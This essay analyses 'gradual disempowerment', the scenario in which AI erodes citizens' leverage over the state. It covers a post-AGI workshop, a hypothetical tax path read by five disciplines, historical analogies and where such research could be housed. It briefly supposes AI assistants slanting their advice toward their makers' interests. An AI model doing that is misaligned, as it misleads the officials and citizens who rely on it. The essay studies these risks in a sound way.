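Researchers use the term "post-AGI" in different ways. The *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*, held in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), was separate from the Vancouver and San Diego workshops and shared no organisers with them. Its organisers worked in machine learning and computer science. They asked how scientists could do research that stays relevant once AGI is everywhere, how human insight could keep pace with automated research, and what would count as a scientific contribution.

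These questions are about one profession's future, but they overlap with gradual disempowerment because scientists could lose influence over science as other people might lose it over the state. Diyi Yang's *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2026) looked at work beyond the laboratory, while Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (2026) was, as its title suggests, for researchers. The ICLR schedule also lists authors for thirteen contributions. Two of those authors, Barez and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, had been on the programmes in Vancouver and San Diego.

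*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, by Subramanyam Sahoo of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, appears to come from the same workshop, but it mentions only "the workshop" and ICLR's schedule doesn't list Sahoo as an author. He argues that AI systems competing for attention will draw governments towards visible crises and away from slow dangers. To keep up, officials will then hand more decisions to AI, lose the skill to question it, and hand over still more.

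Sahoo puts this into an equation. Let C be people's capacity to challenge AI recommendations and D the share of decisions they delegate to it. Each year,

next year's C = C × (1 − δD − α),

where δ is 0.08 and α is 0.09, and α applies only when the capacity goes unused. If people delegate half of all decisions and keep using their capacity, it shrinks by 4% a year and halves in about 17 years. If they delegate everything and stop using it, it halves in under four.

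The equation can't show whether capacity would decline, because nothing in it lets capacity grow. Real agencies train staff and hire new ones. Suppose, ignoring α, that an agency wins back a fraction r of its missing capacity each year. Capacity then settles at

r/(r + δD).

When everything is delegated, it settles at a third of its full level if r is 0.04 and at half if r is 0.08. These levels aren't reassuring, but they are above zero. Sahoo reports that ordinary safeguards only delay an irreversible loss, from about 18 years to about 25, while his own redesign of institutions leads to recovery. The equation as written can't produce a recovery, so that result must depend on something outside it.

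The numbers have weak support too. Sahoo sets δ at 8% a year, partly based on a study that he says found people lost 10–15% of a skill each month when they relied on AI. A loss of 10% a month would compound to about 72% a year. For the effect of disuse, he cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, a psychology article about how people forget words within seconds.

The paper therefore shows that a capacity disappears if delegation erodes it and nothing restores it. Its suggestions for measurement are more valuable. Researchers could check whether experts on prevention leave their posts sooner than colleagues who respond to crises, and how often officials challenge an AI recommendation. A sociologist who studies organisations could collect such data, and would probably also have asked why the paper left out hiring and training as ways to restore the capacity.

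### What came of the meetings

The clearest example of joint work by people from the series is the paper on full-stack alignment by Edelman and colleagues. Its co-authors include Duvenaud, who helped organise the first two workshops, and five people from their programmes: Barez, Gabriel, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Ryan Lowe and Ivan Vendrov. But Lowe presented the work in Vancouver, so the collaboration began before most of them could have met there. Korinek also mentioned a paper with Tom Davidson and two other co-authors on whether automating AI research could set off explosive growth. Davidson comes from AI forecasting, so this collaboration crosses fields, but the paper was almost finished when Korinek spoke.

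In their reflections on Vancouver and San Diego, the organisers name no paper, grant or appointment that began at either event. They were writing within weeks, too early for most results. They could learn more by asking all the attendees who they have worked with since.

Casper, who helped to run the San Diego workshop and has a doctorate in computer science from MIT, has since changed discipline. Shapira introduces him in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* as an incoming assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. Nothing connects the appointment to the workshops, but it allows an AI researcher who worries about companies "enfeebling the public" to supervise students and work on the subject as part of his job in a school of government. The San Diego workshop asked its participants to assume that superintelligent systems would be successfully aligned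 with their creators' goals, but Casper would like to halt research on aligning them in this way.

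## One example read by all five disciplines

Taxes connect most parts of the gradual disempowerment argument. A government funded by taxes on wages needs its citizens to work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by taxes on AI profits to have little reason to keep citizens represented. Each of the five disciplines offers insight into a democracy whose tax base shifts from wages to AI profits.

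The United States has not begun to make it. The U.S. Treasury collected $5,235 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Individual income taxes brought in $2,656 billion and social insurance contributions, mostly payroll taxes, another $1,748 billion. Together they made up 84% of revenue, while corporate income tax made up less than 9%. The combined share of individual income and payroll taxes was about 87% in the first ten months of fiscal 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026).

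US corporate tax revenue fell in the same year that AI companies boomed. UA.News' *US budget deficit rises to nearly $2 trillion in fiscal year 2026*, which relays a CNBC report, puts that revenue at $381 billion, about $70 billion less than the year before, and links the fall to tax cuts that Congress passed in 2025. AI profits can therefore grow for years without becoming government revenue if nobody decides to tax them.

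In *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office projects that the mix of federal revenue will change little, with income and payroll taxes still providing 83% of it in 2036.

These categories overstate how much the government depends on wages, because individual income tax also falls on dividends, capital gains and the profits of many businesses. If AI companies paid out their profits to shareholders, the tax on those dividends would appear under the same heading as the tax on a nurse's salary. The official share could therefore stay near 84% long after wages had stopped providing much of the revenue.

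### A hypothetical path over ten years

The numbers below are invented. They start from roughly the American revenue mix of 2025, with the total set at 100. The example ignores inflation and, for simplicity, counts all individual income tax as tax on wages.

| Year (hypothetical) | Total revenue | From wages | From AI profits | Other | Share from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 84 | 1 | 15 | 84% |
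| 2 | 110 | 88 | 6 | 16 | 80% |
| 4 | 125 | 85 | 23 | 17 | 68% |
| 6 | 145 | 73 | 54 | 18 | 50% |
| 8 | 170 | 54 | 97 | 19 | 32% |
| 10 | 200 | 40 | 140 | 20 | 20% |

Suppose also that elections take place on schedule, that AI systems do what their owners want, and that from year 4 the government uses the new revenue to pay every citizen the same basic income. Five companies pay nearly all the tax on AI profits.

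The government is never short of money on this path. Revenue from wages rises for the first two years, which is consistent with some economic models of automation, and revenue from AI profits overtakes it only around year 7. But by year 10, each of the five companies provides on average about 14% of all revenue, a larger share than all American corporations together provided in 2025.

### How each discipline would read it

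An economist would see a tax base disappearing. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a government can raise from wages, as a share of output, falls towards zero as capital takes a larger share of income. US federal revenue, for example, was 17.2% of GDP in 2025. If workers receive 60% of GDP, an average wage tax of 29% would raise that much, but if they receive 10%, even a 100% tax would not.

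Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving to consumption taxes first. A constant tax on consumption works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth, so it reaches people who live on capital without discouraging them from saving. Consumption taxes would stop working if AI systems began to use a growing share of the economy's resources for purposes that involve no human consumption. At that stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI capital itself. They compare this to harvesting, because whatever people take now can't grow for later. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which is commonly estimated at around 4%.

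A political scientist would begin by asking why the government in that model pays its revenue back to everyone in equal amounts. She would also doubt that the consumption tax makes the government depend on its citizens again. If the tax adds 25% to prices, a citizen who spends a $1,000 government payment hands back $200 of the government's own money, and the government could have saved the other $800 by not paying the citizen. So she would sort revenue by who could withhold it, whatever the tax is called. On the hypothetical path, wage earners could still withhold half of the revenue in year 6, but by year 10 five boards of directors could withhold far more than wage earners could. She would want citizens to secure their payments in law well before then.

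Whether they tried would depend partly on what they thought the payments were. Alaska is a small precedent. It abolished its personal income tax in 1980, when it was rich in oil revenue, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on that revenue. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Many residents regarded the dividend as their own property, and in 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore it in full. The legislature has nevertheless kept paying less than the old formula would give. A sociologist would expect similar fights over a basic income. She would probably recommend that recipients form organisations in the first few years, when many of them still have jobs and can strike.

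A complex-systems scientist would worry that tax reform could come too late. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that past tax innovations, such as the modern income tax and value added tax, responded to major economic shifts, and that some came late. After the Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, it took until 1913 to amend the Constitution to allow one. On the hypothetical path, the share of revenue from wages falls from 80% to 32% in six years. The scientist would also look for a feedback loop in which companies that pay more of the tax gain more influence over the tax rules, and might try to weaken it by spreading the tax over many more companies.

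Technical alignment researchers would examine the advice people get from AI systems. By year 8, officials might use these systems to draft the tax code and citizens might use them to understand it, and the five companies would have built many of them. A researcher could ask each company's assistant the same hundred questions about raising the tax on AI profits and check whether the answers favour the company's interests. If they did, she could retrain a model or recommend independent audits. If every assistant gave excellent advice, she could explain little about why the government might still ignore the people who followed it.

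| Discipline | Which mechanism can it explain? | What can it measure? | What does it take as given? | Can it judge a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Wage taxes shrink as income moves to capital | Labour share, revenue by source, ownership of AI companies | A government that passes the money on | Its cost and its effect on incomes, but not on influence |
| Political science | The government stops needing its citizens' money | Revenue that citizens could withhold, and which demands the government grants | What AI can do, and how soon | Whether anyone could enforce it |
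| Sociology | People see payments as a right or a favour, and organise or stay quiet | Disputes over payments, who wins, and how long the gains last | That people can still disrupt something | How it works in practice, but not when a revolt will come |
| Complex-systems science | Losses pass between the economy, the state and culture | The strength and delay of each link | The list of links | Which link to weaken, once someone has measured them |
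| Technical alignment | AI advice distorts what citizens and officials believe or decide | Slanted answers, and decisions that people later regret | Institutions, and whom the AI should obey | Changes to a model, but not to a law |

### The shell game

When Kulveit discussed gradual disempowerment with specialists, he noticed that they accepted that the system they knew best might stop serving people, but assumed that another system would make up for it. He calls this pattern a shell game, like the street swindle in which the pea is never under the shell that the player picks. He borrowed the term from a complaint that plans for controlling superintelligent AI tend to leave the difficult step to a part of the plan that nobody is examining.

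In the tax example, each discipline relies on a system outside its own field to protect people, and the reliance is circular. In year 8, an economist finds that wages no longer support most people, but expects the state to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. A political scientist doubts that the state will go on paying people it doesn't need, but expects voters to remove any government that stops. A sociologist knows that voters act together only if they understand their situation in similar ways, and expects a democratic culture to help them do so. Someone who studies culture points out that AI systems now write much of what voters read, but expects dissatisfied readers to buy a different newspaper or switch to a more honest assistant. Readers can influence the market this way only if they have money to spend, and by year 8 much of their money comes from the state.

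Each of these answers is reasonable. States do regulate companies, voters do remove governments, and courts, voters and newspapers already depend on each other. But this dependence becomes a problem when the same cause weakens all of them. Suppose that the market, the state and culture each have a 20% chance of failing people. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three occur is 0.8%. If they have a single cause, such as AI making people unnecessary, the probability could be close to 20%. A specialist who relies on a neighbouring system to make up for the failure of her own is assuming that the two would fail independently.

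So at each step we should ask where the rescuing system would get its power in year 8. One encouraging answer is that a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, so falling wages don't automatically weaken elections. But someone has to carry out the result, and by then the officials who could refuse an illegal order might have been replaced by software that can't refuse one.

The alignment researchers' version is to leave the problem to future AI. Kulveit objects that powerful AI will come out of companies and governments that have already adopted weaker AI and rely less on people. He thinks this AI's loyalties will reflect those institutions. Before each citizen could have an AI loyal to her alone, individuals would have to gain a good deal of power from companies and states.

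### Do people avoid the argument, or is it just hard to assess?

Kulveit suspected that ordinary disagreement was not the only explanation. He described intelligent people who followed the economic part of the argument but changed the subject when he reached the state or culture. He also blamed incentives, since AI companies were founded on worries about dangerous technology and have less to offer on the economy. His example was *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Kulveit found it detailed about biology but vague about what would happen once the economy no longer needed people.

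Several readers offered him a simpler explanation, which was that people hear a short summary, think it is probably wrong, and don't trust the author enough to spend an hour finding out. One reader had stopped after the summary because he expected power to become more concentrated, and AI to advance faster, than the scenario assumed. Another pointed out that there are now many grand theories about AI and civilisation, that most are bad, and that each takes effort to check. He guessed that making the argument 50% better would win few new readers, but that a recommendation from someone prestigious would win many.

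Someone objected that the introduction to the original paper takes only ten minutes to read. The reader replied that he had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper, knew the authors, and still found it easy to misunderstand. Others thought the threat was too vague to work on, and asked for detailed accounts of how a particular state might look in five years. One warned that even detailed accounts might not help, because people who agree with an idea usually have no time to act on it.

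The simpler explanation accounts well for people who never engage with the argument, but less well for specialists who engage and then hand the problem to another discipline. We can observe that mistake without a theory about their motives. However, Kulveit was reporting his own conversations and his critics were reporting their own reading habits, mostly within the AI safety community, so these reports aren't much evidence about economists who have never heard of the argument.

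Researchers could test the two explanations by giving economists and political scientists either a general summary of gradual disempowerment or the ten-year tax path, then asking what would protect citizens in year 8. If people fail to engage with the argument because it is vague, the concrete version should get much better answers. If the main problem is that specialists rely on systems outside their field to protect citizens, those who read the concrete version should still do so without asking whether AI had weakened those systems too.

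### Where the disciplines contradict each other

Most differences between the five readings arise because one discipline leaves out a question that another studies. For example, Korinek and Lockwood don't examine whether a government would keep paying its citizens, but a political scientist can study this without disputing anything they prove. In a few places, though, two disciplines make contradictory claims about the same policy.

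One disagreement is about early payments. An economist would start them before wages collapse, so that nobody goes hungry, but a sociologist might fear that comfortable people won't organise while they still have leverage. In the 1990s the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians began to share casino profits equally among its members. Randall Akee and colleagues reported in 2020 that children from the poorer families that received the money were more likely to vote as adults, although their parents were not. This suggests that payments needn't make people politically passive. But voting is easier than striking, and these families lived in a country that still needed workers. Trials of basic income could record whether recipients join unions, attend meetings and protest, as well as how they spend the money.

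Political scientists and sociologists also disagree about whether people can win anything from a government that doesn't need them. In April 1977, disabled Americans and their supporters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the government signed long-delayed rules against discrimination. Few of them could have hurt the economy by refusing to work. They succeeded through publicity, allies and determination, which supports the sociologist. But some of those allies were unions and politicians who had leverage. A better test would compare many disputes over cuts to public benefits. If groups without jobs won as often as equally organised groups with jobs, even without economically powerful allies, the political scientist's worry would look exaggerated.

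The 4% tax on AI capital is harder to agree on. It would take 40% of the return if that capital earned 10% a year, but only 4% of the return if it earned 100%. In the second case, people's consumption could grow very quickly while they controlled a tiny part of what the economy produced. This would be the recommended outcome in Korinek and Lockwood's simple model, but Kulveit and colleagues would call it relative disempowerment. The dispute is partly about whether political influence depends on how much people have or on how much they have compared with others. Researchers could compare regions where poorer residents' incomes grew equally fast but the gap between rich and poor changed by different amounts, and check whether politicians became less responsive where the gap widened. If they did, a 4% tax would be too low to protect people's influence as well as their consumption.

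Finally, some alignment researchers expect good AI advisers to help citizens defend their interests, whereas a political scientist would expect advice to achieve little for people with no leverage. Researchers could test this in local government. Data centres already supply a large part of the tax revenue of Loudoun County, Virginia, so the county depends less on taxing its residents than most of its neighbours do. Yet in March 2025, after residents complained, its elected board ended the automatic right to build data centres in the areas that had allowed them. Researchers could give randomly chosen residents' groups in many such places a capable AI system for dealing with the council. Better results for the groups with AI everywhere would support the alignment researchers' view, while better results only where the council relied on residents' taxes would support the political scientist's.

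### What history, law and moral philosophy would add

All five disciplines could study this path without asking what happened to earlier groups that lived on state payments after the state stopped needing them. Historians know of such groups, including Japan's samurai, who until the 1860s were a hereditary class of warriors and officials receiving stipends from their lords. The new national government took over the stipends in 1871, and they used up roughly a third of its spending. Once conscription began in 1873, the government no longer needed samurai to fight. It began taxing the stipends that year, and in 1876 it forced their holders to exchange them for bonds worth much less to most of them. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and a conscript army defeated them.

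Their former lords, the daimyo, fared much better. They gave up their domains and armies but received a tenth of their old domain's revenue as personal income, and the government took over the domains' debts. Many became rich investors and sat in the upper house of parliament. They kept their wealth for about 70 years after losing their armies, until large fortunes were taxed at up to 90% and the peerage was abolished after the Second World War. The comparison gives reason to doubt that a basic income will last just because a government once promised it. It also suggests that property can survive a loss of power for a long time, at least for a few hundred families whom a new government wants on its side, though this is less reassuring for a population of 300 million.

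Lawyers would ask who the taxpayer is. AI systems can't currently own property, so the profits they make belong to companies, and through them to people. Korinek and Lockwood's later stage, in which AI systems absorb resources for their own purposes, therefore depends partly on what the law allows. It may already allow more than legislators intended. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American rules on limited liability companies would let someone put a company under the control of software and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Other lawyers dispute this, and a legislature could settle the matter by requiring every company to have human owners, though those owners wouldn't necessarily make the company's decisions.

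The law also affects the remedies. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and lawyers disagree about whether this covers an annual tax on assets, so a tax on AI capital might face years of litigation. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, American companies have been allowed to spend unlimited amounts on political advertising that they don't coordinate with candidates. The five companies on the hypothetical path could therefore fund advertising against the tax.

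None of this settles which losses of influence are bad, a question philosophers can help to answer. People willingly give up influence when they let a surgeon decide how to operate, and few would call that a harm. When American women won the vote in 1920, men's share of the electorate fell by nearly half, and justice required it. A philosopher who cares only about welfare might be satisfied with year 10 if the payments were generous and likely to continue. Philip Pettit, who defends what philosophers call the republican view of freedom, would object even if the government never missed a payment. On his account, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her life at will, as a slave is unfree under a kind master. Citizens are therefore unfree if they can't stop the government from cutting off their income.

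One philosopher would therefore want to measure how well people live and how secure that is, while the other would want to measure whether people could stop the government from changing its mind. Both would also have to say whose influence counts. If AI systems turned out to have interests that matter morally, giving them some say might resemble extending the vote to women. An index that recorded only humans' loss of influence could not distinguish between that kind of change and a coup.

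## Where the research could be housed: universities, nonprofits, AI companies and governments

Tracking human influence for decades would take staff, money and data, and researchers mostly get these through an employer. The employer also affects which questions they ask and whether they can publish the answers. Universities, nonprofits, AI companies and governments all employ people who work on gradual disempowerment or closely related problems. The table gives a rough comparison as of late 2026.

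| | Universities | Nonprofits | AI companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | High for people with tenure | Depends on a few donors | Low | Depends on ministers, unless a law protects it |
| Data and models | Mostly what others release | Mostly what others release | The best records of how people use AI | Tax and wage records, and early access to some models |
| Speed | Slow | Fast | Fast | Fast for urgent risks, slow for new programmes |
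| Staying power | Long for departments, short for many centres | Often as long as the next grant | As long as it suits the company | Can change with a minister |
| Range of disciplines | Widest, but in separate departments | Narrow, because staffs are small | Mainly computer science and economics | Mainly economics and technical research |
| Influence on decisions | Mostly indirect | Through advice to governments | Direct, over products | Direct, over policy |

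### Universities

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), a small group started at Charles University in Prague in 2022, has produced the most work on this question. In its founding announcement, the group defined an "alignment interface" as the boundary between two systems with different goals, and criticised researchers for studying one interface at a time, as if the others hardly affected it. Three years later Jan Kulveit, who leads the group, and his co-authors made a similar point about losses of human influence that spread between the economy, the state and culture. One co-author, Douglas, now also describes himself as an ACS researcher.

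The Schwartz Reisman Institute, where David Duvenaud holds a chair, has mainly brought people together, for example by supporting the Vancouver workshop.

Both organisations can mix disciplines easily because neither is an ordinary department. But departments still award most permanent posts, and they hire to fill gaps in their own teaching and research. A political scientist might spend four years with computer scientists measuring how much governments depend on their citizens' work. When she comes up for tenure, her department will ask senior political scientists to assess her, and they may not know how to judge papers from machine learning conferences. A computer science department would know how, but it might find nothing technically new in her papers.

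Economics departments give unusually heavy weight to a few journals when they decide tenure. James Heckman and Sidharth Moktan studied 35 leading American departments and reported in 2020 that economists with three articles in the discipline's top five journals received tenure at a rate 370% higher than similar colleagues with none. The conference paper by Kulveit and colleagues would count for almost nothing toward tenure in such a department.

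Interdisciplinary work also seems to slow people down. A 2017 study by Erin Leahey and colleagues of almost 900 American scientists and their 32,000 articles found that scientists whose work crossed disciplines received more citations but published less, perhaps partly because such work is harder to do. Departments that count publications could therefore disadvantage these scientists without being prejudiced against them. A university can reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, when it hires someone, which publications will count and who will judge them.

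University research centres often do not last as long as the universities that house them. From 2005, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford brought together philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists. According to the institute's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and it closed in April 2024. It had plenty of interested donors, but it depended on a department with different priorities.

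### Nonprofits

A nonprofit can start work on a new question within weeks because its researchers don't have to satisfy a department. But a few people's opinions then decide the agenda. When Forethought, a small research organisation in Oxford, launched in 2025, someone asked whether plans to avoid gradual disempowerment would be in scope. A member of staff said they definitely would be, but that the team disagreed about how valuable the work was. Two members, Fin Moorhouse and Tom Davidson, were fairly worried about such scenarios.

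The staff member was less convinced, partly because of the common argument that people would see the worst scenarios coming. They also thought the more likely scenarios might be "alien" but not especially bad, and that if the outcome was bad, it would be very hard to change the course of history. The questioner replied that a problem could look intractable simply because few people had worked on it.

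The disagreement matters for where the research is housed, because sceptical colleagues usually can't stop a tenured academic from pursuing it, while a few sceptics in a small nonprofit can move the whole organisation on to other work. Forethought has mostly published interviews on gradual disempowerment, including one with Douglas. Its researchers have written more about related dangers, such as small groups using AI to seize power.

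The Windfall Trust is closer to government. The Future of Life Institute had been designing it as a global fund that would own some of the wealth AI creates and pay everyone on Earth a share, but the trust now works mainly as an adviser. IACC's conference profile of its founder, *Adrian Brown*, calls it a "policy accelerator" and lists among its concerns the erosion of the tax base and the strain this puts on governments' accountability. These concerns are very close to the political part of the gradual disempowerment argument.

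*Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* describes the Windfall Trust's main product so far, an overview of other people's proposals. The overview helps an official who needs options quickly, but it can't show which policies would preserve people's influence. The Trust does reach decision-makers. The British consultancy Policy in Practice published a photo of Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, at one of the Trust's events.

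Nonprofits like these depend on unusually few donors, which puts their funding at risk. Much of the Future of Life Institute's money came from one 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, worth about $665 million, from the programmer Vitalik Buterin. The charitable Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $160 million in its first year, but FTX collapsed in November 2022, and many grantees never received the money they had been promised.

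Some donors also have a financial interest in what the research concludes. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest funders of AI safety research, were both early investors in Anthropic. A nonprofit that gets most of its budget from people with shares in AI companies is less independent of those companies than it looks, although Tallinn and Moskovitz have both funded work that criticises the industry and wouldn't necessarily object to research on taxing AI companies.

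### AI companies

AI companies have data that nobody else can collect, as Anthropic's study of disempowerment showed. Anthropic also publishes an Economic Index, which uses anonymised conversations with Claude to track how people use AI at work. The British government plans to draw on the index for its workforce strategy, according to Verdict. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that Anthropic has also published a framework for how the US government should handle job losses from AI. The same company therefore collects the evidence, interprets it and recommends a policy that will affect its own profits.

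Google DeepMind has gone furthest in hiring economists to study the period after AGI. In January 2026 it advertised for a Chief AGI Economist in London. The job description included "the distribution of power and resources", and the work would inform the company's strategy (quoted in Business Today, *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI*). In May DeepMind hired Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist, as Director of AGI Economics (Blockchain.News, *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director*, 2026).

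Some of the results are directly relevant to gradual disempowerment. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses eleven policies on criteria that include "agency and democratic empowerment", whereas most comparisons of such policies by economists consider only income and growth. A DeepMind research paper with the same title uses a group of AI systems to assess 24 policies. It favours a negative income tax, under which the state tops up low incomes, supported by targeted industrial policy. As with a basic income, one weakness is that a government could withdraw the payments.

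*The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) examines what would make AI transform the economy. It distinguishes competence at individual tasks, such as coding, from coordination, which is how well AI agents work together. Companies normally stop growing when organising more people costs more than buying the same work from outside. If AI agents could coordinate cheaply, a company might grow far beyond today's limit. That would matter politically, because a state that taxes a few enormous companies depends on each of them more than a state that taxes thousands does.

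In a note about the essay, Imas adds that AI's effects will probably show up in wages before they do in employment or market structure. Korinek and Suh's simulations suggest that wages may give little warning, so economists outside the company should test both models on the same data.

The essays appear on the DeepMind Institute, a platform which states that they reflect their authors' ideas and not Google's official view. This gives the authors some freedom, though Shane Legg, the third author of *The Economics of Intelligence*, co-founded DeepMind. The programme continued after Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). The institute's list of essays grew from five to eleven that autumn.

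Companies have sometimes interfered with research that could embarrass them. In 2020 Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names. She left in the dispute that followed. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Reuters reported the same month that Google had asked researchers not to show its technology in a negative light in at least three papers.

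In December 2025 *Wired* reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that its economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. OpenAI replied that it had expanded the scope of its economic research.

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published study is accurate. Suppose a company completes ten studies of whether its AI weakens workers' bargaining power, and half find that it does. If the company publishes all five reassuring studies but only one of the others, 83% of the published studies will be reassuring. If companies publicly registered each study before they knew the result, as drug companies do for most clinical trials, readers would at least know how many studies were missing.

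Companies do publish some unflattering results. Anthropic reported that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that put them at risk. But a company can respond to this finding by changing its product as it sees fit. A finding that governments should slow automation, or take ownership of part of the industry, would be a better test of whether a company will publish against its interests.

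### Company money for outside researchers

In August 2026 OpenAI announced grants to 14 projects led by independent organisations, so that others could test and challenge its policy ideas. The announcement, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), says the grants fulfil a promise made in April. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, has committed an initial $250 million to a related programme, according to *OpenAI Foundation Launches US$250M Effort to Prepare Workers for AI Disruption* (Lourdesamy, 2026). Much of that money will help workers directly, but the foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* also proposes studying public wealth funds and taxes on capital.

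The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, so a heavy tax on AI profits would reduce the Foundation's wealth. It deserves some credit for funding research on such a tax. Still, researchers who hope for a second grant may avoid questions the Foundation would dislike. A grant also doesn't give them OpenAI's usage records, which they would need more than money to find out whether AI has replaced an office's purchasing staff.

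### Governments

The UK has built more of the relevant institutions than most countries. The Societal Resilience team at its AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how AI affects society once people start using it. According to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team studies harms that are serious, could come from current or near-term AI, and are feasible to track. It began with overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. Labour market effects are on a longer list of things it would like to monitor.

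Those criteria make sense for a government team that has to show results, but they work against studying gradual disempowerment, which would do most of its damage later and has no agreed measure. The manipulation experiments described in AISI's *Our Research Agenda* come closer to one part of the problem. They test whether AI can change what an individual thinks or does, but not whether a government would still listen to someone whose opinions AI hadn't influenced.

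AISI also funds outside researchers. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for research on protecting infrastructure and social systems. The OpenAI Foundation's programme is more than 40 times as large.

Ministers can change a government institute's purpose quickly. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name, narrowed its focus and signed an agreement with Anthropic (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). AISI still covers some social questions, since its research agenda lists societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. But the government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. Shearer and Davies criticise a former technology secretary, Peter Kyle, for saying that ministers should show "a sense of humility" towards companies such as Google and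 Microsoft.

In June 2026 the Treasury and the technology department opened a second body, the AI Economics Institute. Its chair is Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The institute's prospectus, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (UK government, 2026), includes questions about how AI divides income between capital and labour and how it will affect public finances, but none about whether citizens will keep their political leverage if the government needs less of their work and tax.

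The new institute could obtain excellent data. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) mentions talks with the tax authority and the national statistics office, as well as data from LinkedIn. More than 20 large employers have signed the government's *AI Adoption Insights Agreement*, which commits them to sharing aggregated figures on their use of AI. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised only to "share insights" and work closely with the government, so they can decide what to hand over. The institute will publish "selected analysis", so outsiders may not see all its findings.

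AISI has firmer access to AI systems. Google DeepMind has agreed to give it priority access to its most advanced models, under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*. The two also plan to share data and publish together, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Researchers can use this arrangement to understand the models, but will learn little from it about the factories and offices that use them.

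The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which employed Nora Ammann when she co-wrote the original paper, should be well suited to an unusual question. Digital Catapult's *The UK at the AI frontier* (2026) puts ARIA's funding at £800 million or more, and the law that created the agency stops ministers from dissolving it for ten years. ARIA's *Collective Flourishing* describes its most relevant area, which was meant to find better ways for large groups to deliberate and plan. But ARIA gives each programme director wide freedom, and it has paused all work in this area while the only director, Nicole Wheeler, is on extended leave.

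The seven research areas that ARIA announced in summer 2026 don't include Collective Flourishing. The nearest, according to ARIA's *Opportunity spaces*, is "Trust Everything, Everywhere", on how people and machines can trust each other. A new director could perhaps bring gradual disempowerment into it, but the next recruits start in May 2027, according to Fisher's *Become an ARIA Programme Director*, and would then need time to design a programme before funding anyone.

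### Can a state study its own need for citizens?

A government that measured how much it needed its citizens could use the results against them. Suppose its economists found that a former industrial region now contributed almost nothing to revenue and that its people could no longer disrupt the economy by striking. Ministers might respond by protecting the region's services by law, but they might also cut those services because they saw little risk in doing so.

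A body that ministers don't control should publish the results, because keeping them secret would give the minister an advantage over the region. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility is a useful model. It has forecast the public finances since 2010, often to the government's embarrassment. By law it decides how to do its work and has a right to the government information it needs. Parliament could ask it, or a similar body, to report each year how much revenue still comes from people's work, and how much the government would lose if they stopped working.

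A parliament can repeal a law of this kind, so the law works best while voters still have leverage. If Parliament introduced the report now, the figures would probably be unremarkable for several years, so the government would have little reason to resist publishing them. Citizens would then have a record to compare with later figures. A government that already depended on AI profits might be much less willing to start publishing them.

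### Dividing the work

No single type of institution combines independence, good data and influence, but several could share one study, such as a comparison of towns where employers have replaced workers with AI. AI companies could supply counts of the tasks that businesses in each area give to AI. A government statistics office could link those counts to wages and taxes in a secure facility, and political scientists and sociologists at universities could record how politicians responded to residents. A public research council could pay the university researchers, so that neither the companies nor the ministers under study chose them. The companies could check a draft for personal data and trade secrets but not block its conclusions.

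Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to something similar for the 2020 American election. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led a team of 17 outside academics who took no money from Meta and had the final say over the content of their papers. Meta's employees handled the raw data, and some users agreed to have their feeds changed for the experiments. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023. In these studies, changing the feeds greatly affected what people saw but had little measurable effect on their political attitudes.

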